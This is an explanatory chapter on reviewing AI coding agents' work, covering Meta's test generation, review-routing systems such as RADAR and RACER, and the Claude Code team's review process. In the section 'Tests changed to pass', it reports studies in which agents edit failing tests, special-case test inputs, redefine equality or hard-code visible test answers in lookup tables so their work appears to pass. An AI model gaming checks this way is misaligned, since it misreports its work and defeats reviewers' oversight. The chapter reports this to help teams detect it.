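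Meta now generates tests to find bugs in new changes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that pass on the old version of a program and fail on a proposed change. In the more successful of two methods, a model infers what the change is for, lists ways it could go wrong, plants those faults in the old version and writes tests that detect them. Meta then runs the tests on the change. This method found at least one such failure in 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6% to 3.6% for tests written without seeing the change.

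Most of these failures were harmless, because code changes are usually meant to alter behavior. Of 22,126 tests from all the methods compared, 231 passed on the old version and failed on the new one. Meta used automatic filters and human reviewers to choose which failures to pursue, then messaged 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Four out of five messages were false alarms, but engineers could dismiss one in a few minutes at most. Instead of showing them test code, Meta described what had changed and asked whether they expected it.

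Eight bugs is a small number, Meta had aimed the tool at changes it already considered risky, and nobody knows how many bugs the tests missed. But asking about behaviour rather than test code is a good idea that a small team can copy. If a later patch broke the refund period, the agent could report, "A request on day 30 used to succeed and now fails. Is that expected?" It can't ask this about the first version of the refund feature, which has no earlier behaviour to compare against.

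Someone other than the agent should also decide whether a test result is acceptable. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, proposes for practical purposes to leave that decision to the author of the pull request, and allows that the author may be a machine. If the agent wrote the refund patch, it would then be deciding whether the test results for its own patch were acceptable.

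Meta (2026) also advertises that these tests need no code review, since they never enter the codebase and a person looks at one only when it catches a bug. Skipping review is reasonable for tests the team throws away the same day, but tests it keeps need more care because the next developer will treat their expected answers as correct.

### Weak checks in agents' tests

Tests that agents submit in public projects often check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 sets of changes to test files from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, and found that 80.2% of the sets added only a weak check or none. A test that runs refund code without checking the result, for example, passes as long as nothing crashes, even if the refund is the wrong amount.

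The 80.2% probably exaggerates the problem. An agent that edits one line of an existing test file may add no check because the file already has plenty. In files that agents wrote from scratch, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The classification also depends on a check's form, not its content. For example, a check that the refund is allowed counts as weak because it compares no value, even though it is the right check for day 30. The data end in July 2025, several generations of models ago.

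*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and gives a more favourable picture. It compares 18,375 pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, all merged by April 2026 in the same 391 Java projects. Within a project, and for changes of equal size, the odds that a pull request touched test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent was involved. New tests in the agent-involved pull requests were also more likely to contain a check. In the 95 projects the researchers could build, they detected no difference in how well the tests covered the changed code.

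These results are compatible, since Banik and colleagues had no human-written tests for comparison and counted pull requests that the projects had rejected. Neither study shows whether the expected answers were right. Together they suggest that an agent's tests need about as much scrutiny as a colleague's, and tests for refunds need a lot. Counting tests is no substitute for reading them. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that when agents changed both code and tests, the tests raised coverage of the changed lines in only 35.9% of Java pull requests and 22.5% of Python ones. For the same reason, the extra test cases in the WAYPOINT experiment don't show that the software was better checked.

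Many of the tests an agent writes while it works are for its own use. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models on 500 bug-fixing tasks. The models' test files contained more commands that print a value, which programmers use to see what their code is doing, than checks that the value is correct. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8% of them, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers told four of the models to write more or fewer tests, the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500. The team can therefore delete the agent's scratch files with little loss. Lasting tests may still be useful, since the study didn't measure whether they would catch mistakes made months later.

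### Tests changed to pass

An agent that has to make a failing test pass can repair the program or change the test. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that frontier models often pass the tasks in the ImpossibleBench benchmark, even though no honest solution can. Some edit the tests, while others make the program recognise the test cases or redefine what it means for two values to be equal.

An agent can also cheat without changing the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how agents perform on tests they can see and on tests kept hidden from them. In some of its 30 large programming tasks, agents stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table instead of building the feature. These benchmarks are designed to tempt agents to cheat, so the shop can't use them to estimate how often its own agent would do so.

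An agent's reason for changing a test hardly matters to the reviewer. It might change the day-30 test from "accept" to "refuse" to finish the job faster, or because it has concluded that the code is right. Either way, the one-line diff is the same and the customer gets no refund.

Tests can also become useless if nobody updates them when the code's behaviour changes. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. Agents respond to failures, so they have nothing to respond to when an outdated test passes. In the 391 Java projects, pull requests involving agents modified and deleted existing tests less often than other pull requests. That is mildly reassuring about tampering, but it could also mean that agents leave outdated tests in place.

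### Keeping the tests independent

The main safeguard is to have someone other than the patch's author write the tests. At the shop, the owner and the developer can write a short table of cases and expected answers, including days 29, 30 and 31. One agent session then turns the table and the accepted plan into tests before the refund code is written, so it can't copy that code's mistakes. A fresh session then writes the patch.

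Two sessions of the same model may still misread the rule in the same way, so the separation is only partial. It also doesn't help if a test only checks the program against itself. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, describes a test that stored values in a list and read them back. A faulty multiplication produced the wrong positions, but the program used the same ones for storing and reading, so the test kept passing. A single expected answer from outside the program could have caught the fault. The developer should therefore compare the finished tests with the table, especially at the boundaries. It is also worth keeping a few cases where the patch-writing agent can't read them and letting continuous integration run them.

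The other safeguard is to let the agent add tests freely but require a person's approval to change or delete an existing one. The approval has to cover more than the test files, because changes elsewhere can also make a test ineffective. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to the prepared data that tests use, to saved copies of correct output, and to the markers that tell the computer to skip a test. The shop can name the developer as code owner for all of these. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta takes a similar precaution, barring automated jobs with words such as "test" in their names from merging code without a person involved.

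Some of these changes will be proper. If the owner shortens the refund period to 14 days, the day-30 test has to change, and if the shop drops a feature, that feature's tests should go too. The agent can make approval easy by stating how each change alters the expected result, such as "Day 30: was accept, now refuse." The developer can then check it against the owner's current rule, and if the refund period is still 30 days, she knows the agent has changed the wrong file.

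## Having the agent draft a patch

With an accepted plan and tests based on the owner's rule, the shop's agent can start on the refund code. This step saves the team the most typing but also gives it the most to read. A developer can check the plan in half an hour, but the finished code may run to hundreds of lines that nobody on the team has seen. How the agent divides up and describes the work therefore matters a lot.

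### From a request to a pull request

The procedure has five steps:

1. A developer asks for one step of the accepted plan and says what to leave alone.
2. The agent creates a separate branch for the work.
3. It makes the change and runs the tests and other automatic checks, correcting the code until they pass or it gets stuck.
4. It compares its diff with the request and removes anything that doesn't belong, such as scratch files.
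5. It opens a pull request with a handover note, which states what changed, what the agent tested, what it didn't test and what it is unsure of.

For the payment link, the request could be: "Build step 3 of the plan. Use the test key. Don't edit the checkout or the existing tests. Stop and ask if you need a new package or a change to the orders table." Stating the scope restrains the agent and also gives the developer a boundary to check the diff against.

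The shop can split the job into four patches: the refunds table, the code that applies the owner's rule, the payment link and the screen. A setting hides the refund feature from customers until the release, so the team can merge each patch when it is ready.

Agents often produce much larger patches than people do. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) found that agents' pull requests changing infrastructure code, the files that describe a system's servers, networks and permissions, were about four times as large as people's. Size also seems to hurt a patch's chances of being merged. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found that unmerged agent pull requests tended to change more lines and files than merged ones, though the difference was modest. One maintainer complained, "This is a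 LOT to review".

A small patch shows a reviewer only part of a feature. Someone who sees only the payment link, for example, can't tell whether the screen lets a customer press "Refund" twice. A person should therefore try the whole feature with the test key before the release.

### A handover note for the payment link

The agent's note for the third patch might look like this.

| Part | Handover note |
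|---|---|
| Purpose | Step 3 of the accepted plan. Sends an approved refund to the payment provider and records whether it is pending, paid or failed. |
| Changed | A new file that sends refunds (94 lines). Twelve lines in the file that receives the provider's messages, which the checkout also uses. |
| Different from the plan | One extra column in the refunds table, for the provider's error message |
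| Tested | All existing tests pass. With the test key, one refund succeeded, and one simulated failure alerted a developer. |
| Not tested | A connection that drops before the provider's answer arrives |
| Unsure | After a dropped connection, the code sends the refund again. The provider might treat this as a second refund. |
| To undo | Turn off the refunds setting. This stops new refunds but can't recall those already sent. |

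The request should ask for the "not tested" and "unsure" lines by name, because an agent asked only for a summary tends to list its successes. An agent that has misread the task can also write a fluent description of the wrong feature, so the developer should use the note to decide where to look and check its claims against the diff.

Before she opens it, she spends a minute writing down what could go wrong with the money. The shop might pay the wrong amount, pay the wrong person or pay twice. Then she reads in this order:

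1. Intent: is this step 3, as the accepted plan describes it?
2. Scope: do the changed files match the request?
3. Risky files: which of them could lose money or damage records?
4. Evidence: what did continuous integration run, and do the tests check what the note says they check?
5. Lines: is the code itself right?

This order starts with the reasons to reject a patch that are quickest to check. If the agent has solved the wrong problem, she can send the patch back after two minutes without reading any code.

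When she checks the patch's scope, she sees that the agent edited a file that the checkout also uses. The request only ruled out editing the checkout itself, so the edit is arguably allowed, but a mistake in that file could stop the shop from recording ordinary payments. She adds the file to her list of risky ones and confirms that the tests for ordinary payments ran.

The "unsure" line matches "pay twice" on her own list. She learns from the provider's documentation that a shop can attach a unique reference to each refund request, and that the provider ignores a repeated request with the same reference. She then reads the code that sends refunds and finds that it creates a new reference for every attempt. If the connection dropped just after the provider accepted a refund, the shop would send another request and the customer would be refunded twice. The tests all pass because none of them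 drops the connection.

She asks the agent to create one reference per refund, save it before the first attempt and reuse it on any retry. She also asks for a test in which the connection drops. She still has to read the rest of the payment file line by line, because the note covers only the problems the agent noticed.

### RACER, Meta's tool for repetitive changes

The payment link is a one-off job, but a lot of programming is repetitive, and a team can write a request for that work once and reuse it. Meta does this with a tool called RACER, which Adams and colleagues describe. Each kind of change has a runbook, a stored prompt with the instructions, limits and background the agent needs. Examples include runbooks for removing unused code and for moving code to a newer framework.

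When a developer assigns a task, RACER makes the change in a sandbox, runs the checks and submits a diff. If the build, a test or static analysis (an automatic inspection that doesn't run the code) fails, RACER tries again. It also revises the diff when reviewers comment on particular lines. In another mode, RACER looks for problems on Meta's code-quality dashboards, creates the tasks itself, assigns reviewers and manages the queue.

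At the time of the study, Meta was merging about 3,000 RACER changes a week, roughly 1,770 of them (59%) without human revision.

The 59% covers only changes that Meta merged, so it leaves out any that reviewers rejected or abandoned and is not a success rate. It may also include changes that nobody read, since Meta lets some RACER changes merge without a person. The remaining 41% is arguably more informative, because people revised those changes even though the tasks were well-defined chores with prepared instructions and automatic checks. Some of the revisions may have been matters of taste. A payment link is new and can go wrong in many ways, so it should need more correction.

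The shop could write a runbook for adding a reason, such as "arrived damaged", to the list customers choose from when they ask for a refund. It would include the file to edit, a requirement to add a test, and an instruction to stop if the new reason affects who pays the postage. If reviewers keep making the same comment, the team can add it to the runbook so the agent can follow it in later patches.

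### Security repairs

Agents are well suited to fixing security flaws because they can often demonstrate the problem before trying to fix it. For example, a refund page might take the order number from the web address, so that a customer who changes the number can see somebody else's order. The agent first runs a test in which one invented customer tries to open another's refund page, and confirms that the page opens. It then drafts a repair and runs the test again to confirm that the page is now blocked.

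Reproducing the flaw rules out false reports and repairs that miss the cause, but it only shows that the repair stops one attack. If the agent added its check to the refund page, the same attack might still work on the invoice page. The maintainer, the person responsible for the code, should ask where else the shop looks up orders by number, and may well want the check in the code that all those pages share.

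In an open-source project, the maintainers also have to choose when to publish the fix for a security flaw. Attackers can learn what to try from a public pull request called "Stop customers opening each other's orders" before anyone has installed the new version. An agent working on such a flaw should therefore leave its draft in a private channel and let the maintainers decide when to publish it.

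Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its security agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. This shows that maintainers will accept such repairs. But we can't tell how often an agent's repair is good enough without knowing how many patches the reviewers or maintainers rejected.

### What happens to agents' patches in public projects

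Acceptance rates are easier to find for agents' patches in general. Ehsani and colleagues analysed 33,596 pull requests from 2025, the same set used in the study of weak checks in agents' tests. Projects merged 71% of them. The rate was highest for documentation, at 84%, compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

The 71% merge rate mostly reflects one product, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote almost two-thirds of the pull requests and had 83% of them merged. The other four agents together had 51% merged, with GitHub Copilot lowest at 43%. These rates don't reliably rank the agents, because people may use them differently. Somebody who checks the code before opening a pull request will have more of them merged than somebody who lets the agent open one and checks it afterwards.

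Ehsani and colleagues then took 600 of the pull requests that projects hadn't merged and looked for the reason. They could still open 562.

| Main reason | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No person engaged with it | 228 | 41% |
| It duplicated other work | 142 | 25% |
| It failed automatic checks | 99 | 18% |
| It was unwanted, misdirected or not a real contribution | 46 | 8% |
| The code was wrong or incomplete | 34 | 6% |
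| The agent ignored instructions, or there were licensing concerns | 13 | 2% |

The sample was balanced across agents, so the shares don't describe all rejected pull requests. Still, in two-thirds of these cases, the recorded reason was that nobody engaged or that the work already existed. Other researchers also had trouble finding out what was wrong with the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a clear technical failure in only 36% of 353 rejected pull requests and no identifiable reason in 33%. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 68% of the sample had no clear reviewer feedback.

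A rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate of *p*, the probability of a serious error, in the formula for when a check is worth doing. Some of the neglected patches may have been fine, and others may have had bugs that nobody found. The shop can avoid most of this waste by requesting only changes that somebody wants and has time to read. Reading a patch takes time even if it is rejected. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that rejected bug fixes drew about as many comments as merged ones.

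Many of these studies also use the AIDev dataset, which has grown to 932,791 pull requests according to *VeeReview* (2026). When their results agree, that is partly because they cover the same pull requests, many of them by agents from 2025.

Barrak and colleagues collected 349,156 infrastructure pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026. They separated pull requests openly labelled as agent work from unlabelled ones, which were usually opened from a developer's account but had traces of an agent in their commits. Projects merged 87.4% of the unlabelled agent pull requests and 78.9% of the human ones. Within the same project, however, unlabelled agent pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones.

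Both results can be true if agents do more of their work in projects that merge nearly everything. Take two invented projects:

| | Human patches merged | Agent patches merged | Where human patches go | Where agent patches go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient project | 95% | 91% | 50% | 90% |
| Strict project | 60% | 56% | 50% | 10% |
| Both together | 77.5% | 87.5% | | |

The agent does worse than the developers in each project but better overall. A team comparing its agent with its developers should therefore look at patches both have made to the same code.

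Openly labelled agent pull requests did worse still, at 8.4 points below human ones for the same kind of change in the same project. Reviewers may distrust the label. Another possible reason is that developers who submit agent code from their own accounts correct it first, which would be a good reason to copy them. Barrak and colleagues directly compared only one aspect of quality, and agents and people were level on it. In 2,645 matched pairs, about 10% of each group's changes introduced a potentially wasteful configuration, such as a server count that can't shrink when demand falls.

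### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Benchmarks usually count a patch as correct if it passes hidden tests, which is a lower standard than a maintainer would apply. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. It paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

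The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another and with past decisions, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

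Some of the objections were about style or the project's conventions. In other cases, the patch had passed but didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The newer models did better, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI patches look better than they would in a real project.

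All five models are now old. For newer ones, the closest evidence comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For its FrontierCode benchmark, open-source maintainers write down what they would require before merging a patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a patch has to pass hidden tests and meet a list of criteria that includes the project's own conventions, and it scores zero if it fails any essential criterion. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On the previous version, which had smaller tasks, they scored 54.6% and 53.3%.

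These are average scores, so they don't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches, and they can't be compared with METR's figures. Cognition also deliberately chose harder tasks. But the scores do suggest that passing tests is still weak evidence that a large patch is ready to merge, even with much stronger models, and the code that could send a refund twice would also have passed its tests.

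### How people read agents' code

Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests. Projects seem to choose which ones to skip. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 69% of agent pull requests for tests went without review, compared with 41% for restructuring and 25% for bug fixes. For human work, the range was 8% to 14%. Reviewing bug fixes more often is sensible, but tests that the team keeps need review too.

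Wu and colleagues report that Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers had difficulty reviewing unfamiliar agent code and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Passing tests are weak evidence, since METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed, and they are weaker still when the agent also wrote the tests.

Reviewers also seem to grow more lenient toward agent pull requests as they review more of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 developers who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Between the first and second halves of each developer's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.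 Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient toward everyone.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people look less carefully after many uneventful reviews. They argue that if reviewers had merely learned to trust good code, they would have approved more of it while commenting as much as before. But comments usually point out problems, so an equally careful reviewer would approve more and comment less if the code improved. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved during those months.

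Review times don't settle the question either. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that could be time in a queue. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for signs of declining effort in the wording of comments, but half the comments were 11 words or shorter, which left little text to analyze. The follow-up used the same dataset, so its finding that approvals rise with experience isn't independent confirmation.

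Habituation is still a reasonable worry, especially given how quickly the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped refusing dangerous commands. An easy precaution is to have the reviewer name one specific thing she checked, such as "a dropped connection can't send the refund twice". She can't honestly write that without having looked, and her colleagues learn much more from it than from "looks good".

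### Who answers for the patch

Open-source maintainers receive patches from strangers, so several large projects have written rules on who must understand an AI-assisted patch and take responsibility for it. The Linux kernel allows coding assistants, but only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must review what the tool wrote and take full responsibility for it. The project also asks contributors to name the tool.

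LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, adopted a similar policy in January 2026. Contributors must read and review everything a model has written before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions altogether in 2024. Projects revise these rules often, so contributors should check the current text before submitting.

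A ban is hard to enforce because a maintainer often can't tell which tool a contributor used. The Linux and LLVM rules also depend on honesty, but a reviewer can at least check whether a contributor is following them by asking a question about the patch. If the contributor can only paste the question into the agent and send back its reply, nobody has understood the patch yet.

The shop can adopt the same rule by having whoever asked for a patch read it first and put their name on the pull request. For the payment link, the developer should be able to explain, without asking the agent, what happens when the connection drops.

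## Matching human review to the risk of each change

A person can read all four of the shop's refund patches, but larger teams now produce more code than their reviewers can keep up with. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the average change merged by a person was 105.9% larger than a year earlier, and each developer made 51% more changes a month. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

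A team in this position can have people skim every change, or it can use a routing policy, under which they read some changes properly and others not at all. Routing uses fixed rules, a risk score, an automatic code reviewer or some mixture of these to determine whether each change needs approval from zero, one or two people. An automatic code reviewer is a model that reads a finished patch, unlike automatic action review, which approves an agent's commands while it works. In terms of the formula for when a check is worthwhile, routing incurs *c* only where *p* × *L* is large.

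### How RADAR routes a change

Meta's system is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. It can approve a change and merge it, and it sends whatever it doesn't approve to a person. It first looks at who or what wrote the change:

- A fixed script, such as one that updates an outdated command everywhere, follows the same rule each time. People vet the script once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the model reviewer.
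- A script that calls a language model can produce something different each time, so RADAR checks every change individually.
- RACER, Meta's agent for repetitive chores, has to qualify separately for each chore. Over the previous 60 days, the chore must have caused no production incidents (faults that affect a live service), few reverts and few rejections, and Meta must have merged enough of its changes for that record to mean something.
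- A human developer needs an eligible role and a place on an on-call rota, which gives Meta somebody to contact if the change goes wrong.

When human review is matched to risk, two chores by the same agent can get different treatment because one has a history of reverts. This approach doesn't treat AI involvement as a risk in itself, unlike the sign-off rule that Amazon disputes.

RADAR then sets aside changes that people must review however safe they look. These include changes to open-source code and to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on companies' financial reporting and audits. A refund system at a large listed company could easily fall under that law. RADAR also excludes changes by human authors that touch certain files or contain certain phrases.

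The next step is the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely a change is to do harm, mainly by causing a production incident. Meta expresses the threshold as a percentile, so P20 means only the safest 20% of changes qualify.

| Source of the change | Typical threshold | Changes that can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Human developer | P5 | The safest 5% |
| Most AI tools and bots | P20 | The safest 20% |
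| RACER chore with a strong record | P50 | The safest 50% |

People face the strictest threshold, possibly because a chore's record covers hundreds of similar changes, whereas a developer's next change could be almost anything. Each part of Meta can set its own thresholds, and one has loosened its threshold for bots so much that the score effectively no longer stops them.

A model reviewer then reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as formatting, comments, extra logging or the removal of unused code. It also looks for signs of risk, such as a logic error, a security hole or a large structural change. If it finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. Otherwise, the reviewer approves the change only if its confidence score is at least 8 out of 10.

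RADAR also limits each RACER chore to between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on the chore's record. The limit is a sensible precaution because a chore with a faulty instruction will probably make the same mistake in every file it touches.

Finally, an approved change from a bot waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. If nobody does, it merges, so these merges fall outside a limited role. Human authors can merge a change as soon as it passes and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it also passes a stricter check, it needs no review at all. Reviewing afterwards is fine for a help page, but if a change made the shop pay a refund twice, a later review wouldn't recover the money.

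### Why low incident rates don't make review unnecessary

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them, handling up to 25,000 a day. Adams and colleagues report that its changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

These figures are good evidence that Meta can identify a large pool of changes that rarely cause trouble. They don't show that human review adds nothing, because RADAR selected those changes for being safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that ordinary changes cause 100 incidents per 100,000, while low-risk changes cause one per 100,000 with human review and two without it. RADAR's changes would then have one fiftieth of the ordinary incident rate, even though removing human review had doubled their incidents. To measure the effect of human review, Meta would have to send a random half of the changes that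 qualify for RADAR to human reviewers and compare the two groups.

The ratios may make RADAR look slightly safer than it is, because Adams and colleagues calculate them from all the changes RADAR reviewed, not the smaller number it merged. If all the reverts and incidents came from merged changes, the rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be a little over half that of other changes, and the incident rate would still be very low, at about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

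A footnote gives more direct evidence, though it is a judgement made in hindsight by Meta, which runs the system. Its experts examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

Meta also relaxed a threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say safety held steady, but they don't give the earlier approval rate or the incident rates for each period, so it is hard to tell how much the new threshold affected approvals or safety.

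They report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. Perhaps they mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long. They also report a 35% reduction in the time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, which is at least possible.

### What a risk score leaves behind

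As an example of how the Diff Risk Score can work, Adams and colleagues describe a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Apply that to 10,000 changes, of which 20 would cause an incident:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Changes that would cause an incident | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Rate | 1 in 83 | 1 in 1,125 | 1 in 500 |

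The score is useful, since a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless. If nobody reads the unflagged changes, eight of the 20 bad ones reach the live service unless a test or another check stops them. RADAR's own thresholds are stricter than this, so eight isn't an estimate of how many bad changes it misses.

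Whether this is a good trade depends on what the reviewers would otherwise do. In the earlier invented example, a careful reading costs $60 and catches 70% of serious errors, while a skim costs $5 and catches 20%.

| Policy | Cost | Bad changes caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Skim all 10,000 | $50,000 | 4 |
| Read the 1,000 flagged changes carefully | $60,000 | 8.4 |
| Read all 10,000 carefully | $600,000 | 14 |

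Carefully reading the flagged changes costs slightly more than skimming every change and catches twice as many errors. Carefully reading the other 9,000 too would catch another 5.6 errors, at about $96,000 each. Many teams would be right not to pay that for ordinary bugs. But a score that predicts only whether a change will cause an incident doesn't measure how serious the incident would be. A slow page and a thousand double refunds could get the same score, so a team also needs rules that override it.

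A small shop that makes 500 changes a year might have only one incident a year to train such a score on, so it has to rely on rules about which files a change touches, perhaps supplemented by a model's estimate of the risk.

### The Claude Code team's process

Anthropic's Claude Code team has a more ambitious goal than clearing away the simplest changes. It wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without any increase in reverts or incidents. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the process as of October, when Claude was writing about 90% of the team's code:

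1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reads the diff without having seen the first one's work.
2. On the pull request, continuous integration runs again. Several agents look for bugs, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate review covers security. A failed test or an unresolved finding blocks the merge.
3. A classifier decides whether no person, one or two must approve.
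4. A merge queue repeats the checks on the latest shared code with the change added, because two patches that work separately can fail together.
5. After the merge, the feature stays behind a setting. Anthropic's staff use it first, and the team then releases it gradually while the author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble.

Changes to some files always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, lists billing, the automatic updater and the continuous integration files among them. The updater especially belongs on this list because a bug there could prevent users from receiving the fix.

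From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%, so the people who deal with them may not have had less work. The fall in the share is encouraging, but better models or better tests could also explain part of it. Some failures may never appear as reverts, because the team can turn off a faulty feature by changing its setting. The team also tracks incidents, but Wang gives no incident figures for those months.

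Wang counts the time people spend repairing bad code as well as the time they spend reviewing it, since a team gains little by moving hours from one to the other. Agents can also spend too long on review. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) notes that the team also had a problem with a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

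### What automatic code reviewers catch and miss

Automatic reviewers are good at finding bugs by tracing what the code does, which is tedious for people. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken its login system. The automatic reviewer caught the problem, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it.

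The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the code review tool. The tool reported problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate is probably higher because they may ignore a bad comment without marking it.

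None of these figures shows how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI deliberately lets its reviewer miss some, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer should post a comment only if its expected value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

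Suppose a finding would save $100 if correct, takes $10 of a developer's time to check, and does $20 of further harm if it is a false alarm. If it is 50% likely to be correct, its expected value is $50 − $10 − $10 = $30, so the reviewer should post it. At 20%, the expected value is $20 − $10 − $16 = −$6, so the reviewer should not. But if the possible bug is a $40,000 double refund, the reviewer should post the finding even at 20%.

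A reviewer tuned this way helps a person who is going to read the code anyway. It is less suitable as the only reader, because a lack of comments may only mean that its confidence was too low to report a problem. Meta's model reviewer has the opposite bias and sends a change to a person at any sign of risk. A team that wants a reviewer to approve changes should tune it like Meta's and accept more false alarms.

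OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself on OpenAI's servers. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human work. In a separate test, the reviewer's performance fell faster on model-written code than on human code as researchers gave it less computing time. Cutting back on review may therefore be riskier for agents' patches, although the test covered only bugs that people had already identified. The models are a year old, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the differences. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

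A reviewing agent's settings determine what it looks for. By default, Anthropic's tool doesn't report missing tests or formatting problems, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*. A team can add its own checks in a file called REVIEW.md. The shop could write "Every refund request must reuse its saved reference when it retries", and every reviewing agent would receive that instruction. But the tool can't apply an unwritten rule, such as the owner's promise to a wholesale customer.

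Anthropic's review never blocks a merge by itself. If it crashes or runs out of time, the pull request can still go ahead, so the team has to check that the review finished before concluding that it found nothing.

### The argument over merging without a person

When Anthropic launched the tool in March, it wrote that approving a pull request was "still a human call". By late November, it offered Claude Ship, which, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026), can review and fix pull requests and approve those that a team's policy allows.

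Companies that skip human review mostly defend the practice with results. The web-hosting company Vercel reports in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that it merged 671 low-risk pull requests without review and reverted none. The 95% confidence interval for the revert rate extends to 0.6%, or about four in 671. That rate would be acceptable for a help page, and Vercel still requires human review for high-risk changes. Like Meta's figures, though, this result applies only to changes that somebody had already judged safe.

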